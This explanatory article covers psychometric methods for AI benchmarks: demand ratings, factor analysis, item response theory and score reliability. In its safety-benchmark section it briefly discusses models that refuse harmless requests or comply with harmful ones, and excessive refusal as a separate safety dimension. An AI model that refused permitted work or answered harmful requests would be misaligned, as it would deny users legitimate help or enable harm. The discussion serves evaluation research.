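Atypicality is how unusual an item is, and so how unlikely it is to have appeared in books, tests or websites. Measuring it helps control for contamination. If a model does well on common logic puzzles but badly on unusual ones with the same logical demand, its success on the common ones may come from memorization.

Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need for the item. It controls for what Zhou and colleagues call amalgamation, which is making an item harder by adding more easy work to it. Ten simple additions scored as a single item require no more quantitative reasoning than one addition, but they give a model ten chances to make a mistake.

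The third extra dimension, unguessability, is the percentage chance of getting the item wrong when guessing or following obvious cues. It would be 75 for an ordinary question with four options and close to 100 for a good open question. Each item gets this as a nineteenth rating, separate from the 18 scales because no ability corresponds to it.

Zhou and colleagues use volume to reinterpret *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues. Models in that study solved small puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi with a few discs, but failed on large ones. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models could not really reason. By ADeLe's ratings, the larger puzzles mainly had more volume, while their reasoning demands stayed moderate. A Tower of Hanoi with 3 discs takes 7 moves, and one with 10 discs takes 1,023. A hypothetical model that got each move right 99.9%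 of the time would solve 99% of the 3-disc puzzles but only about 36% of the 10-disc ones, even though it reasoned equally well about each move.

This is a good answer to the claim that the models could not reason at all. But volume is extraneous only if the construct excludes it. Someone who wants an agent to carry out a thousand-step plan could reasonably count keeping to the plan as part of the ability.

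### Reading an ability score off a curve

With rated items, an analyst can give a model a separate score for each of the 18 demands. For natural science, the procedure is as follows:

1. Group the items by their level of natural science, leaving out any item that has a higher level on another scale.
2. Calculate the model's success rate in each group.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to these rates.
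4. Read off the level at which the curve passes through 50%.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B gets 4.3 for natural science. It should therefore solve half of the items at a demand level of 4.3, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5, provided that nothing else in those items is more demanding. (Officially the score is the area under the curve, which usually gives the same number.)

The first step left 3,785 items for this score, and Llama solved 62% of them. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5 would bring the average below 40%. The ability score would stay at 4.3, because the success rate at level 5 would not change and the fit gives every well-filled level equal weight. The ability score is meant to describe the model alone, without depending on the mix of items as the average does.

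The example is simpler than real cases, though, because it adds copies of old items. New items at level 5 in natural science might also need level-5 mathematics. Llama would probably solve fewer of them, so its natural science score would fall. According to the supplement, the method does depend on which demands occur together in the items. ADeLe scores have an advantage over scores from factor or item response models because they stay the same when other models are added to the comparison, but they can still change when the items change.

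The 15 models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and the newest date from about the start of 2025. Their knowledge scores mostly rose with model size. Models trained to reason at length scored higher on logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, on modelling minds.

### Comparing demands with claims

Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to audit benchmarks against two criteria named after properties of medical tests. A benchmark is sensitive to an ability if the demand levels of its items for that ability have a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. It is specific if the mean level is below 2 for every demand it does not claim to test.

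None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria, and 15 were not sensitive to any of the abilities they were supposed to measure. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | What it claims to measure | What it was sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Applied and social science |
| TempReason, TimeQA, MenatQA | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge |
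| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention and scanning |
| SAT | Critical thinking, problem-solving, analysis | Atypicality |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | Applied science |
| OmniMath | Olympiad-level mathematical reasoning | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, identifying relevant information |

OmniMath is the most valid of these benchmarks, since two of its four demands match what it claims to measure. A high score on TimeQA could mean mainly that a model knows many everyday facts.

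A benchmark can fail the sensitivity criterion and still measure the ability it is meant to measure. Ten items that all need logic at level 3 have a standard deviation of 0 and fail, even though none of them can be solved without logic. Ten items at levels 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and pass. The second set is more useful for comparing models of very different ability, but the first would be fine for checking whether a model has reached level 3.

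The results also depend on how the team mapped each benchmark's claims to the audit's categories. The team mapped MedCalcBench's stated aims to formal science, natural science and quantitative reasoning, and so counted attention and scanning as an unwanted demand. But those aims include extracting a patient's attributes from the text, which requires attention and scanning when the record is long. Another team might have counted the same result as a success.

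The supplement's audit of benchmarks cited as evidence about reasoning is more convincing because it compares demands directly. The school word problems in GSM8K have low reasoning demands. The science questions in GPQA have middling ones, and most of their difficulty comes from specialist knowledge. GPQA-Diamond, the harder subset, has slightly lower reasoning demands than the full set. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is harder than its predecessors mainly because its items are longer and more unusual. USAMO 2025, a set of six olympiad proof problems, is an exception, with logical demands at levels 4 and 5.

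These differences help explain how one model could seem good at reasoning on one benchmark and bad at it on another. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH (another olympiad benchmark), 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH.

### Predicting success on unseen items

If the ratings describe what makes items hard, they should help predict which new items a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to estimate the model's probability of success on an item from its 19 ratings. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text. One averaged numerical representations of the words, and the other was a small Llama model trained to make the same prediction.

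They measured success mainly by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to an item the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. A predictor based only on the model's average accuracy scores 0.5, because it gives every item the same probability. On new items from tasks in the training data, the ratings scored 0.84, about the same as the trained Llama. On tasks left out of training, the ratings scored 0.81, the trained Llama 0.79 and the word averages 0.74. On whole benchmarks left out of training, the ratings fell to 0.75, and the other two predictors fell much more.

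The ratings also gave more realistic probabilities. On familiar tasks, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 1 percentage point, compared with 4 for the Llama and 3 for the word averages. Once the items had been rated, training took about 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor. Training the Llama took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the predictions were right, and the average for new tasks was lower.

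The supplement reports what happens with fewer ratings, again as averages over the 15 models.

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

For the overall rating, the team asked GPT-4o how difficult each question was from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, that rating alone achieved about four fifths of the full set's improvement over chance. The 18 scales are therefore useful more for explanation than for prediction, since a developer can't learn from a single difficulty rating whether a model lacks logic or chemistry. In the last row, the three extra dimensions alone predict a good deal, so benchmark scores depend a lot on things that no benchmark claims to measure.

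The scales can predict success without measuring what they are named for, because a random forest will use any rating that correlates with failure. For example, if models failed long questions more often and GPT-4o rated those questions as needing more metacognition, the metacognition scale would help predict success even if metacognition had no effect on it. The ratings also describe what an item seems to require, but a model may solve it another way.

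Predictions were also worse for some strong models. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.80 for GPT-4o but 0.67 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. Few items were hard enough to challenge o1, so there were few failures to train the predictor on.

### When an item needs several abilities at once

Scoring one ability at a time can overestimate how well a model will do on problems that require several abilities at once. The distilled DeepSeek model scored 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH. Its ability scores are 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for abstraction, and most of the hard problems are at level 4 on these scales, with a few at level 5. Taken one at a time, the scores suggest that the model should solve about half of the problems. But each problem requires all of these abilities together, along with a high level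 of mathematical knowledge and metacognition, and the model can fail on any of them. Comparing the two profiles correctly suggests that the hard half will be harder than the easy half, but greatly underestimates how hard it is.

The method can also attribute a failure to the wrong ability. Suppose an item requires mathematics at level 4 and law at level 3, and a model's ability is 6 in mathematics and 1 in law. The model fails because it doesn't know enough law. The failure lowers its mathematics score, because mathematics is the item's highest demand. It doesn't affect the law score, because the first step excludes the item from the law curve.

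A strong ability may sometimes make up for a weak one, as when someone who can't work out a distance remembers it. Zhou and colleagues explore this with a formula that needs no training. It turns the gap between each ability and the matching demand into a probability, as in the one-parameter model from item response theory, and then averages the probabilities. If a model is two levels above one demand and two below another, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Their ordinary average is 0.50, and their geometric mean, which gives the weakness more weight, is 0.32.

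Across all the models, the ordinary average predicted success with an AUROC of 0.741 and the geometric mean with 0.738. A compromise between them did best, at 0.757, so partial compensation fits the data slightly better than either alternative. The formula assumes that every ability can make up for every other to the same degree, which is unlikely. A model can skip a calculation if it knows the relevant fact, but it can't make up for misunderstanding the question by calculating well.

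### Above level 5

ADeLe's scales have no upper limit in principle, and Zhou and colleagues present this as an advantage over percentages, which stop at 100. In practice the rubrics stop at 5+, and the battery has very few good items at that level. For o1, only 13 level-5 items count towards the score for modelling minds. Scores above 5 are extrapolations that depend on assuming every model's success falls to zero by level 20. If a model solved every item up to level 5, a steep curve crossing 50% at level 6 would fit the data as well as one crossing it at level 19.

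This affects a trend analysis from August 2026, which plotted ADeLe scores for 21 models against their release dates. The leading models' scores rose along roughly straight lines on nearly all of the ten groups of scales and are now above level 5 on every group. The volume scale is logarithmic, so a straight line on it means that the length of the tasks models can handle has grown exponentially. The overall rise is clear, but the exact slope above level 5 depends partly on the choice of curve. The analysis also had no scores for Claude models, and like ADeLe itself it covers only text, not vision or robotics.

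The same analysis includes a human reference point based on 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test for 13- and 14-year-olds. The analysts defined a hypothetical pupil who solves every question that at least 20% of real pupils got right and fails all the others, then gave this pupil ADeLe scores. Leading models overtook the pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on every group of scales where a comparison was possible. The pupil represents someone near the top fifth of the class, but the comparison is approximate because real pupils at that level miss some easy questions and solve some hard ones.

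Romero and colleagues' scale, a follow-up to ADeLe based on the world's population, would replace ADeLe's rule of thumb with estimates based on people's results. The August analysts used some of Romero and colleagues' data but considered the extrapolation to the whole world too fragile to rely on. For the same share of people, the new scale's level is also one lower than ADeLe's, so a model's score on one scale can't be compared directly with a human level on the other.

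## Checking which abilities the scores reflect

Demand ratings come from reading the test items, so models' results can provide a separate check. If two tests draw on the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Factor analysis uses such correlations to infer a few variables that could have produced them.

### From correlations to loadings

Suppose a large number of models take three tests, and their scores correlate as follows (the numbers are invented).

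| | Algebra | Word problems | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | | |
| Word problems | 0.72 | 1 | |
| Logic puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

The simplest explanation is that one factor affects all three scores. Each score is then the factor multiplied by the test's loading, plus an error that the other tests don't share. If the analyst first rescales the factor and every score to have a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Multiplying algebra's two correlations and dividing by the remaining one gives the square of algebra's loading:

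0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

Algebra's loading is therefore 0.9, and the other two are 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8 and 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7.

The factor explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance in the three tests (the squared loadings), or about 65% of the total. It explains 100% of the common variance, the part that the tests share, because the loadings reproduce all three correlations exactly. Researchers report both kinds of percentage, and the share of common variance is higher.

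With several factors, the model becomes a matrix equation, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, writes as

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's test scores, f is its level on each factor, L is the table of loadings and e is the list of errors. Principal component analysis, a related method, leaves out e. As Kearns points out, it therefore treats a quirk of one benchmark, such as an awkward answer format, as part of the capability.

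### Choosing the number of factors

Suppose there are two mathematics tests and two reading tests. Tests of the same subject correlate 0.64, and tests of different subjects correlate 0.16 (again invented). To decide how many factors to keep, analysts usually calculate the eigenvalues of the correlation table, which divide the total variance among different combinations of the scores. With four tests, the eigenvalues add up to 4, and here they are 1.96, 1.32, 0.36 and 0.36.

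The Kaiser rule keeps a factor for each eigenvalue above 1, so it finds two factors. But random scores also produce some eigenvalues above 1. Horn's parallel analysis therefore keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from random data with the same number of tests and test-takers. Other methods keep the factors before a sharp drop in the eigenvalues, or weigh each solution's fit against its number of factors.

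The number of factors a study finds can depend on the rule it uses to decide how many to keep. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) mentions a study that found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks using the Kaiser rule and a threshold for total variance. Studies that use parallel analysis on language models often find only one factor.

### From three factors to one

In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined the scores of 29 models, including versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from the HELM collection. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. Three factors, which the researchers called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, together explained 82% of the variance.

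Training a model to follow instructions correlated with higher reasoning scores (0.44) but lower language modelling scores (−0.50), which is some evidence that the factors are distinct. However, most of the tasks behind the language modelling factor measured how well a model predicts the next piece of text, while other tasks asked for answers, so that factor may reflect a shared format as much as an ability.

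With barely more models than tasks, the results were also fragile. The comparative fit index, which measures how well a factor model reproduces the data, was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Two tasks had loadings slightly above 1 on the reasoning factor, which can indicate an unstable solution.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models, which remained after they removed near-copies from the 3,862 on a public leaderboard. Scores on 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 among human ability tests. A general factor explained about 66% of the total variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

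Their study also tested CHC theory. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers decide beforehand which tests should load on which factors, and assigned three tests each to fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. The model failed, producing negative variances, which are impossible. A possible reason is that HellaSwag, which they had assigned to fluid reasoning, correlated 0.95 with a reading test but only 0.45 with an elementary mathematics test assigned to the same factor.

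Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly too. Ilić and Gignac chose a model with a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading, and allowed three pairs of tests to share extra variance. Because they made these changes after seeing the data, the final structure needs checking on other language models. The battery was also narrow, with no tests of vision, short-term memory or speed, which may have made the general factor look stronger.

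Later studies also found a dominant factor. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Parallel analysis gave one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They concluded that many current benchmarks measure the same underlying construct. Zhu also found one factor among 12 benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of the same firm's leaderboard. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 out of 12, and the next was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data could produce. Because both studies used the same source, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

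*AI Cartography* (2026) describes the naive assumption behind many leaderboards, which is that each benchmark measures a distinct ability and that these abilities are uncorrelated. The strong correlations in all four studies contradict this assumption.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor dominates, it makes sense to give each model a single score for it. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them, then gives higher scores to models that do well on harder benchmarks. A model's expected score on each benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its index score increases, much as the chance of answering an item correctly rises with ability in the one-parameter model from item response theory.

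This makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have taken entirely different tests, but models released in between connect them. The index also keeps working after individual benchmarks become too easy.

The case for the index is that a benchmark's subject makes little difference to how models rank. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. But it warns that sparse data spread over a long period can raise correlations, because "models separated by years differ on almost any task".

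Benchmark scores still show some structure after the index is removed. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names this pattern after Anthropic's Claude models. The name is partly a joke, but it suggests that an additional factor may reflect one company's priorities rather than a separate ability.

### Whether one factor means one ability

A general factor can appear even if models have separate abilities. Suppose mathematics and reading are unrelated among models released at the same time, but newer models are better at both. If progress over time contributes a variance of 4 to each ability and everything else contributes 1, the correlation between the two abilities across all the models is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

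Suppose the earlier two mathematics tests and two reading tests each have a loading of 0.8 on their own ability, and the two abilities correlate 0.8. Tests of the same subject still correlate 0.64, but tests of different subjects now correlate 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The eigenvalues become 2.66, 0.62, 0.36 and 0.36, so both the Kaiser rule and parallel analysis would keep one factor. Yet a buyer choosing between two new models would learn nothing about their reading from their mathematics scores.

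Real scores do correlate with release dates. Zhu extracted three factors to compare the first with the others, and found that release date explained about half of the variation in the first (R² = 0.505). Adjusting every benchmark for release date reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33, so its size is uncertain. Zhu also notes that the adjustment removes real progress. The adjusted scores are useful for comparing models of the same age, but they aren't evidence against that progress.

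Shared training data is another possible reason that scores on different tests are correlated. Companies train their models on much of the same internet text, so a model that has learned more of it may do better on many unrelated tests. Companies also try to raise their models' scores on the same well-known benchmarks, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out, and no similar process links the scores of people taking an intelligence test.

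There is an old argument in psychology that a general factor doesn't require a general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* traces it to a 1916 paper by Thomson, who thought that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small processes. As an invented example, suppose each test depends equally on 60 independent skills and any two tests share 45 of them. Every pair of tests then correlates at 45/60 = 0.75, about the average correlation Ilić and Gignac found in language models, even though no skill is general.

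Factor analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict similar correlations. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning what models have learned from training. Testing the explanations requires an experiment, such as training a model heavily in one subject and checking whether its other scores rise.

Retaining a single factor also doesn't prove that the other differences are noise. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the rest. For four benchmarks of paid work and tool use, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but statistically significant, even though no rule for choosing the number of factors had supported keeping three. The plain average did better with prediction methods based on decision trees, but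 those methods were less accurate overall. One score seems to capture most of the differences between these models, but probably not all of them.

The general factor may also be weakening as companies specialise, though the evidence is thin. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the first principal component of scores on four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. With only four models in the later group, one unusual model could account for the fall.

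### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns tried to account for model size directly, because he thought earlier factor studies had left it out of the analysis and so mistaken it for an ability. Scaling laws do take scale into account, since they predict performance from a model's size or the computing power used to train it. But the versions that also estimate capabilities use principal components, which make no allowance for measurement error.

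His structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. Each model has several capabilities, and each capability depends partly on size:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + the model's own deviation

Each benchmark score then depends on the capabilities, weighted by loadings, plus a separate error for that test. In an invented example with w = 0.4, a model with 70 billion parameters is expected to be 0.4 × log(10), or about 0.92, higher on that capability than one with 7 billion. Two models with 7 billion parameters have the same expected capability and differ only in their individual deviations from it.

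Kearns also transforms the scores, because accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line forever. If a task has two options and a model gets 80% right, correcting for guessing gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Kearns then uses the log odds of this figure, log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

He fitted the model to the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and logic problems. Parallel analysis of the original scores suggested five factors. The table gives the two largest factors' shares of common variance under three versions of the analysis.

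| Analysis | Largest factor | Next largest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor model | 72% | 16% |
| Transformed scores, size left out | 41% | 37% |
| Transformed scores, size included | 41% | 36% |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size, and that including size shows it was an illusion. The table doesn't support this well. The dominant factor had already split when he transformed the scores, and adding size made almost no further difference. The three main factors in the final model also still correlate with size.

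The factors are plausible. One loads mainly on counting and simple parsing, and another loads on tasks such as detecting sarcasm and judging causes. A smaller one, found mostly in the largest models, loads on following a sequence of events and tracking objects as people swap them. But every task was multiple choice, so the shared format may have contributed to the correlations.

The transformed version without size fitted best in absolute terms, but the version with size did better on two measures of fit that penalise unnecessary complexity. To compare predictions, Kearns hid one task at a time, trained on the lowest 80% of its scores and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for scaling laws with principal components and 3.56 for size alone.

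His model therefore clearly improved on using size alone, but its lead over the principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, and about 70% of its total advantage came from a single task about the timing of events. Modelling both size and error is sensible, but these results don't yet show that it predicts better than the existing method.

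### Items that need more than one ability

Factor analysis usually works with total scores, so it can't show that half of a benchmark's questions measure something different from the other half. Multidimensional item response theory works with individual answers. For two abilities, the formula is

logit P = a₁ × ability₁ + a₂ × ability₂ − d

The logit of P is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, log(P / (1 − P)). The weights a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly success on the item depends on each ability, and a larger d makes the item harder. With one ability and a weight of 1, the formula reduces to the one-parameter model.

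A hypothetical item from a safety benchmark has weights of 1.2 on reasoning and 0.3 on safety, with d = 0. An average model scores 0 on both abilities.

| | Reasoning | Safety | Logit | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +1 | −1 | 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Model B | −1 | +1 | −1.2 + 0.3 = −0.9 | 0.29 |

The less safe model passes far more often. Model B could match it without reasoning any better only if its safety rose from +1 to +7, because −1.2 + 0.3 × 7 = 0.9. A benchmark made of such items would mostly measure reasoning, even if it were called a safety benchmark.

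### BenchMIRT

A similar result appears in published benchmarks. *BenchMIRT*, released by the Allen Institute for AI in September 2026, applies the method to 100 models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks are meant to test general reasoning and ten to test safety, but the analysis did not use these labels. It found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared when they repeated the analysis.

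Most benchmarks lined up with the dimension their names suggest, but the bias benchmark BBQ was much more closely related to reasoning than to safety. One of its questions, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, requires a model to track who is who as well as avoid prejudice about age. BBQ also had a loading of 1.01 on reasoning in the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, and Desai and colleagues found that it correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ was therefore linked to reasoning in three analyses with different models and methods, so a low score is weak evidence of bias by itself.

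WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security, was also more closely related to reasoning, but in the opposite direction. Ai2 counts a refusal or a failure to supply the knowledge as the desired result, so models that reason better tend to score lower. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can't help someone build a weapon, since a model without the knowledge couldn't, but it doesn't show that the model recognises dangerous requests and declines them.

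WildJailbreak combines harmful requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that it should answer. Success on the harmful requests was associated with safety, and success on the harmless ones with reasoning. Averaging the two scores can hide opposite faults. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a model that refuses everything and one that answers everything would both score 50%.

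HarmBench also contains different kinds of items. Its standard requests, such as one for a phishing email, were associated with safety, as were requests that supply some context and ask the model to act on it. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, were much less strongly associated with safety. A model might fail to write out a song because it follows the rules or because it hasn't memorized the lyrics, and Ai2 doesn't establish which.

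The benchmarks can still be useful despite these results. BBQ's items, for example, may reveal bias in models that can easily solve the reasoning part. But a developer who sees the score improve should check whether the model became less biased or just better at reading the questions.

### How the sample and the axes affect the result

Safety may involve several dimensions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench alone, found that one dimension was too few but could not identify what the others represented. The benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) cover compliance with harmful requests, excessive refusal, harm that depends on context, and truthfulness. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another. BenchMIRT's single safety dimension may be an average of several dimensions that appear as one mainly when the analysis also includes reasoning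 benchmarks.

The results depend on which models are tested as well as on the questions. If every model refused every harmful request, their scores on those items would not vary, and no analysis could find a safety dimension in them. The HarmBench audit therefore limits its conclusions to the models it tested. ADeLe's ability scores avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on which other models are tested.

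Models from the same family are also not independent samples, so 100 related models provide less information than 100 unrelated ones. In Zhu's data, some rows were the same model with different reasoning settings. Keeping one row per model removed only 7 of the 96 rows but raised the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 90.2%. Because this share changed so much, it is a poor basis for saying exactly how general models' abilities are.

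Item-level analysis needs even more data. With two abilities, BenchMIRT estimates two weights and a difficulty for each question, or more than 100,000 numbers in all. It estimates each set of three from the answers of at most 100 models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard estimation tools come from human testing, which usually has more test-takers and far fewer items. Models' abilities may also form clusters instead of spreading out smoothly. Conclusions about a group of several hundred questions are therefore safer than conclusions about a single question.

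A further difficulty is that the data don't determine where the axes go. In the invented safety item, the logit was 1.2 × reasoning + 0.3 × safety. Define two new variables, "overall" as reasoning plus safety and "balance" as reasoning minus safety. The same logit is then

0.75 × overall + 0.45 × balance

For Model A, overall is 0 and balance is 2, which gives 0.9 as before. Every model's predictions stay the same, so no number of answers could show that reasoning and safety are the real dimensions rather than overall and balance. Analysts usually rotate the axes until each item depends mainly on one of them, because the resulting axes are easier to name. An axis can also flip direction, as in one of Ai2's plots, where a lower value on the safety dimension means a safer model.

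Rotation also changes how much variance each factor seems to explain, even though the total stays the same. This is another reason not to read much into the fall from 72% to 41% in Kearns's analysis.

A builder can remove some of this freedom by deciding in advance which items depend on which abilities, as in a Q-matrix, and fixing the other weights at zero. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this with 35 mathematical abilities. With enough fixed zeros, the axes can no longer rotate freely, and the data can contradict the builder's theory. This happened when Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four human abilities to language models.

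## Checking that scores are stable and predict other performance

Factor analysis works well only if scores are fairly stable. If models' reading scores move by ten points whenever someone reruns the test, they will correlate weakly with scores on other reading tests, even if all the tests measure the same ability. Unstable scores are also poor predictors of how models will perform elsewhere.

Reliability is easier to study in models than in people. A person who takes a test twice may remember it, but a tester can send a model the same prompt a hundred times with no record of earlier attempts. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so repeated runs show how much a score depends on chance. Rewording the items shows how much it depends on phrasing, writing a parallel set to the same specification shows how much it depends on the particular questions, and adding a second grader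 shows how much it depends on the grader. A score can be stable under one of these checks but not another. For example, with the randomness switched off, a model may give the same answer in every run but change it when someone renames the people in the question.

### The standard error of a benchmark score

Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 items right, or 80% (all the numbers in this example are invented). If the items are a random sample from a large pool of possible items, the standard error of the score is

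√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the model's score on the whole pool is probably between 76.5% and 83.5%.

Repeating the test removes only part of this uncertainty. Suppose the model always solves 350 of the items, never solves 50, and solves the other 100 half the time. Its score then varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging over many runs eliminates that variation, but the standard error falls only from 1.8 to 1.5 points, because most of the error comes from the choice of items. Reporting only the spread between runs therefore makes the score look more precise than it is.

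Similar items also provide less information than unrelated ones. If the 500 items are 125 groups of four rewordings, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the squared standard error grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, which brings the standard error to 2.3 points. If the four rewordings always gave the same result, the test would in effect have 125 items and a standard error of 3.6 points.

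When two models are tested on the same items, the tester should compare them item by item. Suppose a second model scores 77%. The first model solves 40 items that the second misses, and the second solves 25 that the first misses. The standard error of the 3-point difference is √(40 + 25 − 15²/500) / 500, or 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from just below 0 to about 6 points. The 3-point lead on 500 items is therefore not quite clear evidence that the first model is better.

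Psychometricians also express reliability as the share of the variance in scores that does not come from random error. A rough estimate is 1 − (standard error / standard deviation of the models' scores)². With a standard error of 1.8 points, the reliability is about 0.80 for models whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and about 0.97 if the standard deviation is 10. The same benchmark is therefore less reliable for ranking close rivals than for ranking a mix of strong and weak models.

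### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on both repeated and reworded prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 prompts that should be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change details of the picture. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times.

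The usual score is the share of single attempts that are correct. The researchers also calculated a much stricter one, the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each. For a prompt that the model got right c times out of six, the chance that four of those attempts, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A single mistake in six attempts lowers this to 5/15, or one third. A model that made that one mistake and got everything else in the family right would have an ordinary score of 96% for the family and a strict score of 33%.

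The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt and averaged 86% on the strict measure. A model with a 97% chance of success on every attempt would get all 16 right only 61% of the time, so the errors must be concentrated on certain prompts. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts, and its chance of getting a prompt right four times in a row was 97.5%, so it is almost always right on most prompts and almost always wrong on a few.

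Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" to mean being consistently correct, which is what a user wants. In the psychometric sense, reliability is only consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly reliable. Rerunning the same prompts on GPT-6.2 Astra would show almost no instability, but rewording them does affect its results, and its strict score over whole families is 92.4%.

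Kelly and colleagues interpret such results as failures to use an ability consistently, because every leading model solved at least one prompt in nearly every family. But some variants may be harder than others. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failures. People attempted only the original prompts, so nobody knows whether people would have found that variant harder too.

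The checks on the grading are also incomplete. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the answers, and Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed a sample of those marked wrong and found that about 3% might deserve credit. That review would not have caught wrong answers marked right. The researchers also released 112 of the prompts, which rank the models almost exactly as the full set does (a correlation of 0.97). This is weaker evidence of stability than agreement between two parallel tests, because the full set includes the released prompts.

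The results are most useful as a warning against treating a single average as a measure of an ability. The last two columns give strict scores for two of the benchmark's four areas.

| | Single attempt, all prompts | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

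Gemini 4 Carbon's 95.6% average combines nearly perfect results on symbolic tasks with much less reliable results on vision tasks. When the researchers reduced how much the model reasoned before answering, its strict score fell by 42 points in mathematics and algorithms but only 3 points in vision. If the average measured a single ability, both scores should have fallen substantially.

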